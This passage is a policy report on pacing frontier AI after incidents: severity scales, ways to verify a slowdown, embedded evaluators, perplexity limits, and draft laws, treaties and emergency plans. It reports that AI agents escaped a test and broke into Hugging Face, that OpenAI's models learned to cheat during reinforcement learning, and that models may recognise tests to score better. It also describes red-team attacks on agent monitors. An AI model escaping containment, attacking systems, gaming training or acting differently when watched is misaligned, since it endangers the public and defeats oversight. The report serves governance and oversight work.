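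The Hugging Face break-in is hard to assign to a single level. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it involved several indicators and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. By that standard the break-in was probably level 3, since Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually shut the agents out. Officials who disagreed about the level could easily disagree about the response.

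A shared scale would still be useful if its designers resolved such cases in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the nuclear industry's standard incident categories save governments from negotiating what the categories mean during a crisis. He also cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

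Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests a broader plan for loss-of-control incidents that covers containing the system, stopping the threat and making society better able to withstand the damage. Both plans depend on diagnosing what went wrong. If a company stops only one model after an incident when others have the same fault, the response will be too narrow, and officials will need evidence about the other models to justify a wider halt.

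## How could anyone check that a slowdown is being kept?

Once several companies or governments agree to slow AI development, each can gain by cheating. A developer that secretly keeps training while its rivals wait can take the lead, and one that expects its rivals to cheat has reason to cheat too. In the earlier example of a two-player race, a player would wait only if it thought its rival was more than 40% likely to wait too. Verification can give rivals that confidence even if they don't trust each other.

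Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Suppose that secret training gains a developer G if nobody notices and costs it L if somebody does, because its rivals resume training or governments punish it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L)

If a cheater gains 30 when undetected and loses 20 when caught, inspectors need a 60% chance of catching the cheating to remove the incentive to cheat. If heavier penalties raise the loss to 70, a 30% chance is enough.

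Anyone checking a slowdown also has to catch cheating quickly. At the rate of progress METR measured in November, a developer that cheated for six months while its rivals paused would have models that could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rivals' models could. After one month of cheating, the tasks would be only about 21% longer.

Inspectors could check how much computing power a developer uses, what its staff are doing, and how capable its models are. They need more than one of these checks. A company can stay within a computing limit and still improve its models with better algorithms. Evaluators inside a company may not know about a secret data center elsewhere, and capability tests cover only the models that a developer hands over.

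### Counting and locating chips

Training a frontier model takes so many specialized chips that it is hard to hide. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A run at that limit would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

But a fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years the hidden cluster could train an equally good model in about 11 months. A long slowdown would therefore need a falling limit on computing power or restrictions on algorithm research, and algorithm research is much harder to observe. Barnett and Scher list open questions, including which computing power governments would have to monitor during a halt and what they could control besides chips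 and security.

Chip tracking would start at the factories, since only a few can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number in a register when it leaves the factory, require owners to report sales, and compare the register with the chips they find in data centers. Chips that companies had bought and resold before the register existed would be the hardest to trace.

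Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a machine nearer the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had built location software that customers could choose to install on its newer chips.

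### Inspecting data centers

Governments can look for large data centers without anyone's permission. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips might draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 average American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling systems and power lines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey of ways to detect unauthorized AI development, separates remote methods such as satellite imaging from methods that require access to a site or special hardware. Remote methods can show inspectors where to look, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing.

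Inspectors on site can count chips, check serial numbers and examine how the machines are connected. A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to verify, because inspectors can disconnect the power, seal the equipment, and come back to check the seals and electricity meters. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras similarly. If the chips stay on to serve customers, inspectors also have to find out whether any of those chips are being used to train a new model.

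Scher and Thiergart acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible. They think physical inspections and other kinds of access can often replace these methods, so strong political will could make up for missing technology. A warning shot might create that will, but governments would still worry about letting a rival's inspectors into buildings that hold military or commercial secrets.

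Inspectors will also raise false alarms. If they check 200 data centers a month and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month. So an agreement needs a way to settle suspicions, such as a second inspection at short notice, before anyone treats them as proof of cheating.

### Confirming what a cluster ran

When a cluster trains a large model, its chips exchange huge amounts of data. Serving customers usually requires much less communication between distant parts of the cluster. Inspectors could measure this traffic with network taps, which copy or count the data passing through a cable. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but the groups couldn't easily train a large model together.

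Traffic measurements work best for detecting pretraining. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which can look like ordinary customer use. Traffic measurements alone might therefore miss the kind of training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026.

Inspectors can learn more by rerunning part of the work. The developer records the code, data and intermediate results for everything its chips do. Inspectors pick short segments at random, repeat them on a trusted machine and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded segments are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors need to know how large a difference is normal. The trusted machine must also not leak the developer's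 code to its competitors.

A third approach is to have the chips produce signed records of what they ran. These records could reveal less to inspectors than a full copy of the work, but every party would have to trust the chips. The Chinese government, for example, might suspect that an American chip was secretly designed to spy or falsify records.

Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts about how to combine these methods. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programs.

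Several imperfect layers can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six independently has a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six will miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a government that hides an entire data center defeats all three hardware layers at once. All three layers that rely on people would then miss the violation 12.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen combination can create new vulnerabilities, and note that researchers have yet to study many practical questions in detail.

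### Evaluators inside the company

Hardware checks can show that a cluster trained a model, but not whether the company followed its safety rules in training it. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would check whether the company followed those rules. They would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

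His precedent was banking, where examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, work inside the largest American banks. They can demand records, and the agency can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. They still miss things. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from its examiners.

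Anthropic was the first company to act on Amodei's proposal. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, a step the White House accord also encouraged. The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

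*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Evaluators with this access could verify some promises fairly easily. For example, to check Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research, an evaluator could use the company's records to compare the date training ended with the date the model was first used in research. It would be harder to judge whether the company had spent those 14 days well.

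Evaluators can't easily find work that the company keeps out of the systems they use, such as a secret project on rented chips. They also learn little about other companies. A shared slowdown would need evaluators at every leading developer, using similar standards, and some way to compare their findings without revealing trade secrets.

### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside assessment depends on access. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to July 15. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. Outsiders who had read only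 the company's safety policy would not have known about it.

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

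If the risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, that reassurance won't last as they improve. A regulator who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic might let training continue longer than the evidence justified.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore had reason to be more confident in the monitoring than people who had seen the full report.

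But the October review did not test embedded evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the underlying records. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after receiving its comments.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't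 discuss.

This would be a serious problem in a shared slowdown, because rivals would want the same information to judge whether a company was keeping its promise. One solution would be a small verification body that could see the evidence from every company but publish only its conclusions. Companies would then have to trust that body with their most valuable secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believed they had not reached sensitive information.

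The November assessment also showed how hard it is to enforce a limit on speed. Anthropic publicly put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its private central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If a rule allowed a factor of up to 2, the company would appear to comply, but the uncertainty would be much larger than the remaining margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

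### Are embedded evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR were bound by the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw because of these conflicts of interest.

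Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's right to publish answers part of the criticism, and its October findings were unflattering. But the most important difference from banking remains that Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't make its examiners leave. Amodei wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, which could give them legal authority. Until then, the arrangement is weakest when a company has something serious to hide, because the company then has the most reason to end it.

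METR's size is another limit, although it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Small teams can find important weaknesses. In spring 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research. But tracking everything that several large companies do, over a period of years, would take far more people than these short exercises.

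Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring that risk, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the alignment tests a company reports. She therefore wants evaluators to focus on producing and publishing new evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could challenge the conclusions, and the public could judge the evaluators too.

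Her objection applies more to promises like "our model is safe," which are very hard to verify, than to promises like "we did not start pretraining before January." During a slowdown, evaluators could check simple promises about dates and computing power while researchers worked out how to test claims about safety.

### Measuring capability with perplexity

A slowdown is meant to limit models' capability, so another option is to measure capability directly. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's capability relative to people, as Lotz reported. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

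Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Evaluators look up the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For a passage of n words:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words in a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.9, for a perplexity of about 2.1. If the limit were 2.5, only the second model would be past it, so its developer would first have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

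Perplexity is more practical than many other tests because it takes little compute to calculate, changes smoothly as a model improves, and doesn't require anyone to grade answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that tests based on long tasks are becoming harder to build. The best public models can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, so researchers need even longer tasks to find their limits.

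On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is strong because developers can make a model more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text. They can train it to use tools, give it more time to reason, or have hundreds of copies work together. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents shared a message board, and perplexity would not have measured what they could do as a group.

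Companies normally want their models to score well, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. A company could game the test by submitting an inferior version of its model or leaving out training data that resembled the test text. Evaluators could reduce this risk by choosing the model themselves and testing it on secret, newly written text. They would also need to measure perplexity per character, because different models divide text into different units.

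After the incidents of 2026, the third objection may be the most important. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would have reason to spend their spare computing power on reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's models learned to cheat. A rule meant to slow dangerous progress could then encourage the training most closely linked to the break-in.

There is also no obvious way to set a perplexity limit relative to human intelligence. People are poor at predicting the next word, and language models overtook them at it years ago. Governments would have to base the limit on what earlier models with similar scores could do.

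Perplexity could still work as one of several warning signs. An unexpectedly large improvement might show that a company had used more computing power or better algorithms than it had declared. But a steady score would not prove that its models had stopped gaining capabilities, so evaluators would also need to test agents on long tasks and monitor reinforcement learning.

### What could start within weeks

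The table gives rough estimates of how long each method would take to prepare, based on what it still lacks. The estimates assume that the governments or companies involved want to cooperate.

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Governments already collect both | An agreed list of sites to watch | Weeks |
| Sealing idle clusters | Seals, cameras and electricity meters | Trained inspectors and permission to enter | Weeks within one country, months between rivals |
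| Embedded evaluators | METR's team at Anthropic | Teams at other companies, legal authority | Weeks by invitation, a year or more by law |
| Perplexity tests | Companies' own measurements | Shared secret text, rules for choosing the model | Weeks for rough figures, months for a reliable test |
| Chip register | Manufacturers' sales records | Records of resold and smuggled chips | 6 to 12 months |
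| Remote location checks | Software for some newer chips | Coverage of older chips, protection against tampering | Under a year for newer chips, several years for most chips |
| Network taps | Commercial monitoring equipment | Devices that rival governments both trust | 1 to 2 years |
| Rerunning recorded work | The basic technique | Secure shared facilities, agreed error margins | 1 to 2 years |
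| Signed records from chips | Some built-in security features | New chips that rivals can inspect and trust | 3 to 5 years |

In the first weeks after an incident, the most practical rule would be a simple one, such as a ban on all training at the largest known data centers. Companies could declare their clusters, shut down those they used only for training, and let evaluators read the records of the others. Governments could watch for large undeclared sites. These checks would not reliably detect small clusters or better algorithms, but neither would give a cheater much advantage in a month or two.

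Keeping a slowdown going for years would be harder. Companies would want to use their chips to serve customers, so inspectors would need to tap network traffic or rerun recorded computations to tell permitted work from secret training. Small hidden clusters would also become more dangerous as algorithms improved. An agreement could begin with simple shutdowns and relax them as verification improved, which would give companies a reason to help improve it.

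Chip design takes the longest, and engineers can't easily add some security features to a finished chip. Even if manufacturers began selling suitable chips in 2029, data centers would keep using older ones for several years, and inspectors would have to count, seal or physically watch them.

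## Which policies can be ready before an incident?

Inspectors could start checking a simple slowdown within weeks, but governments would have to agree on one first. They can agree that quickly only if somebody has already done most of the work. A ready-made proposal has a finished text, a legal basis (an existing power to act or a clear way to create one), a trigger that defines when it applies, and a named body to carry it out. It also needs sponsors who will push for it and a way to amend it when circumstances change.

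Chatham House sets three requirements for what it calls "off-the-shelf" agreements. Governments should settle in advance what the agreement covers, what each country must do, and roughly how the parties will handle violations. The rest should come in modules that governments can choose to fit the crisis and amend later. The agreement should also use existing enforcement bodies, because new ones take time to build. Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. A full American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it.

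A good proposal can be ready before an incident and still go unread. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay about influencing laws after an AI crisis, argues that safety advocates already have proposals but lack relationships with the people who write legislation. Members of Congress tend to rely on their staff, who call experts they already trust. In 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue within days, on terms the essay traces largely to a three-page Treasury proposal from months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, Congress drew on recommendations that a cybersecurity commission had published nine months before, but it did not pass the resulting law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022.

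The essay acknowledges that the winning proposals in its examples came from inside government. This makes them better evidence that preparing early helps than that outside groups have influence. An outside group probably has to persuade an agency or a congressional committee to adopt its draft before the incident happens. Industry has a head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

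### A national law on Amodei's five principles

In his November 30 essay, Dario Amodei outlined a US law for companies at the frontier of AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what each principle would require:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
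- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to admit them.
- A speed limit: a company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later models.
- Pacing: the law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

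Most of these duties begin with routine events, such as the start of a training run, so the law could work without an incident. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

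The speed limit is the most specific part. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety and security teams can use a new model immediately.

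A waiting period delays research by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model. If six generations of models were still to come and all research stopped during each wait, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total and 60-day waits would add 360. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project that lets research continue during the waits. They estimated that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126.

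Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the same group's modeling, so they don't confirm each other independently. But they suggest that the wait alone would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

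The wait also needs a careful definition of a "much more capable" model. If the law covers only improvements of at least 10%, a company could make five improvements of 9% each and end up with a model 54% better without ever waiting. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The wait would start when the company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.

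An auditor would also have to know what all the company's computers were doing. Otherwise, the company could use the new model for research on machines that nobody monitored, as Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). He wants companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power among research, safety work and customers, and he wants outside auditors to check the reports.

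The five principles are still an outline, and legislators would have to add definitions, penalties and a budget. Prospects for a bill improved in November, when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Senate Democrats have said AI will be a top priority. But President Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Stanton quotes two public policy professors who disagree about whether that could happen. Steven Cohen of Columbia University thinks a bipartisan majority of that size is unlikely, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. A serious incident might persuade enough Republicans to override a veto.

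### A treaty drafted in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written the full text of an example treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many calculations to train. Under the treaty, people could still use existing models.

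Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier hidden-cluster example, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper limit. Small unmonitored groups could therefore train modest models but not large ones. Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time, so the treaty also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify.

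The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A small council can change the limits faster than a conference of all members. A separate technical body would coordinate inspections, but the two governments could also check on each other independently. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a project that was heading toward superintelligence. This could start a conflict, so governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify it.

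The treaty would take effect when governments signed it, with or without an incident. The institute lists drawbacks that would make signing hard: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, and the controls could help authoritarian governments. The proposal includes a staged version that builds up to the full treaty, and those stages would suit Chatham House's modular approach. After a moderate incident, for instance, governments might accept chip tracking but not a ban on large training runs.

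Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether a treaty like this should be the goal. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a national cap that would let AI companies use only 15% of their computing power for research that makes models more capable. They estimate that the cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an explosive period of AI self-improvement by about a year. They don't expect it to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and want governments to use the year to put a lasting agreement in place.

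### An emergency plan with graded warnings

Laws and treaties take months to adopt even when the text is ready. An emergency plan covers the first hours and days, when officials can use only the powers they already have. Chatham House recommends powers that activate automatically under defined conditions. These powers should let officials demand data, restrict operations temporarily and contact other governments, while courts and transparency rules limit abuse.

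*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a graded warning system based on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The system would cover models that companies use internally, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. Company staff and outside testers would report dangerous behavior to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a group of specialists, such as the one for loss of control. Each group would have a plan agreed in advance, with steps such as disconnecting a model from the network, and would refer the worst cases to the National Security Council.

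Between emergencies, three measurements would determine how strictly a company had to control a model. One estimates how much damage the model could do if it were misaligned:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, or how many systems and users it can affect. A and R range from 0 to 1. A fully autonomous model (A = 1) with a C of 100 scores close to 0 if it is sealed off from other systems, because R is close to 0. If it escapes and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 50.

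This is a serious weakness, because OpenAI also believed that its models were sealed off before they attacked Hugging Face. The formula could have rated them almost harmless the day before. Mehta proposes a minimum R for very capable models, but a minimum of 0.01 would still give a score of only 1 in this example. The minimum should probably depend on how well outsiders have tested the barriers around the model.

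Another measurement counts the hours that experts have spent attacking a model to find faults, giving more weight to independent testers and those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as much as five hours of sending it questions.

The last measurement is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model that recognizes tests could score better than it deserves. Mehta would therefore also tighten controls immediately if a test found a dangerous ability above an agreed threshold, regardless of the other measurements.

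Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, evaluate them. The system's main gap is that neither agency currently has the legal authority to make companies report incidents or obey orders about them. The system would have to start as a voluntary pilot, and a company with something to hide could stay out.

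An emergency plan also has to specify what officials would order. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest ordering companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. They think the US government could impose this with very little preparation. In a milder version, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research that companies publish openly, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Either order would limit training while sales continued, the opposite of the June 2026 ban on sales of Anthropic's best models.

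Companies might still ignore a plan when the time came. Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans in which a company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act once its own trigger was met. He thinks such preparation is underfunded because everyone benefits from it but only a few pay. Triggers also need to be set well, because repeated false alarms lead people to relax the rules, and a trigger that is too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

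The table compares how ready the three proposals are.

| What is needed | Law on the five principles | Draft treaty | Mehta's warning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | An outline | A full example text | A detailed design |
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | Agreement between governments | None for compulsory reports |
| Trigger | Starting to train or use a frontier model | None; governments decide when to sign | Incident reports and risk scores |
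| Body to carry it out | A government agency, licensed testers | US–China council, technical body | Two existing agencies without the necessary powers |
| Sponsors | Anthropic; Senate Democrats want some AI law | No government so far | No government so far |
| Way to amend it | An agency can lengthen the wait | The council can change the limits | Yearly review, faster in emergencies |

The draft treaty has the most complete text but the least political support. The national law has the most support, but it is only an outline, so nobody could vote on it in January.

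### What had people drafted before July 2026?

Several ideas in the autumn 2026 responses predated the Hugging Face break-in. In early June, Anthropic was asking AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In March, Chatham House recommended emergency channels between governments, six months before the United States and China set up their hotline. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, so the recommendation may not have influenced the two countries.

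The testing principle also dates from June, when Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory outside testing, prompt incident reports and a government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing at the same time. The essay applied the blocking power to deployment, but by November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. The summer's incidents, which happened during model tests, probably contributed to this change. Congress hasn't passed either version.

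The waiting period went from a blog post to company policy in less than four months, but it was first proposed after the break-in. On August 5, Lifland and colleagues proposed that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. On November 11, annawang adapted the idea into a wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. On November 30, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. Amodei called the wait a promising proposal, which suggests that it came from someone else, but its similarity to these posts doesn't prove that he took it from them.

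The idea became much weaker as the wait shrank from nine months to 14 days. Anthropic could adopt a short wait without a law, a new agency or the agreement of its competitors. Mandatory testing had a head start of several months, but it needs Congress to act.

### When a prepared text fits the wrong incident

Anyone drafting a policy before an incident has to guess what will go wrong. In his June essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws in earlier years because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Even a bill introduced after an incident can have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, left out most structured testing.

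Modular drafts reduce this problem if each module covers an action the government may need to take, whatever caused the incident. After a cyberattack, a laboratory accident or an escape from a test, officials may need to preserve evidence, inspect a company or stop a training run. They could use one module without the others.

Broad wording also helps, because it lets officials change their plans. In 2008, the US Treasury asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. It soon decided that buying shares in the banks would work better, and the law's wording allowed this. But broad wording also gives officials more power that they could misuse.

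### Could weak measures close the window?

A company that announces a modest safeguard may satisfy the public before legislators act. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85.

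The modeling partly supports Häggström. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, although he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which he thinks would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is automating research. He also sees some value in practicing, because a trial can reveal loopholes before Congress copies the rule.

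Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that doesn't cooperate can put the public at risk. Senate Democrats were still planning legislation at the end of November, so the voluntary measures hadn't ended the chance to pass a law by then. A subtler danger is that legislators will start bargaining from 14 days because a company has shown it can accept that wait. Supporters of a longer wait could reduce this danger by putting 60 to 90 days into a finished bill before January.

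### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* counts the USA PATRIOT Act as a case of successful preparation. Officials already had surveillance proposals that lacked enough political support, and these became the core of the law within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Critics of the law see the same history as a warning. Congress set 16 of the law's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, a power to demand business records, lasted until 2020.

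Expiry dates therefore force a vote but don't guarantee that a power will end. Court review adds protection, but people have to insist on it when the text is written. The Treasury's three-page proposal in 2008 would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions, and Congress removed that provision. Whoever prepares the emergency text has a reason to leave such limits out, so legislators and civil liberties groups should see the drafts before an incident.

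A fixed expiry date causes a different problem for AI, because companies that know a training ban will end after 90 days can spend that time preparing to race. The ban could instead last until investigators had found the cause of the incident and tested the repair, with a maximum length that only a new vote could extend. Duties to report incidents and preserve evidence restrict companies much less than a training ban, so Congress could make those duties permanent and let only the exceptional powers expire.

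## Which work should be done before an incident, and which can wait?

Drafting emergency laws, building ways to verify a slowdown and developing tools to investigate AI models all compete for the same people and money. Some of this work is useless unless somebody finishes it before an incident. Other work is better done afterward, when people know what went wrong. Four tests help to tell them apart:

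- Does the work take longer than the policy window is likely to stay open?
- Does it depend on details that only the incident will reveal?
- Is it useful even if no slowdown comes?
- Would other people do it anyway once they were alarmed?

Work is most worth starting before an incident when it takes a long time, doesn't depend on the incident's details, is useful whether or not an incident happens, and would otherwise go undone.

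### An 11-week window

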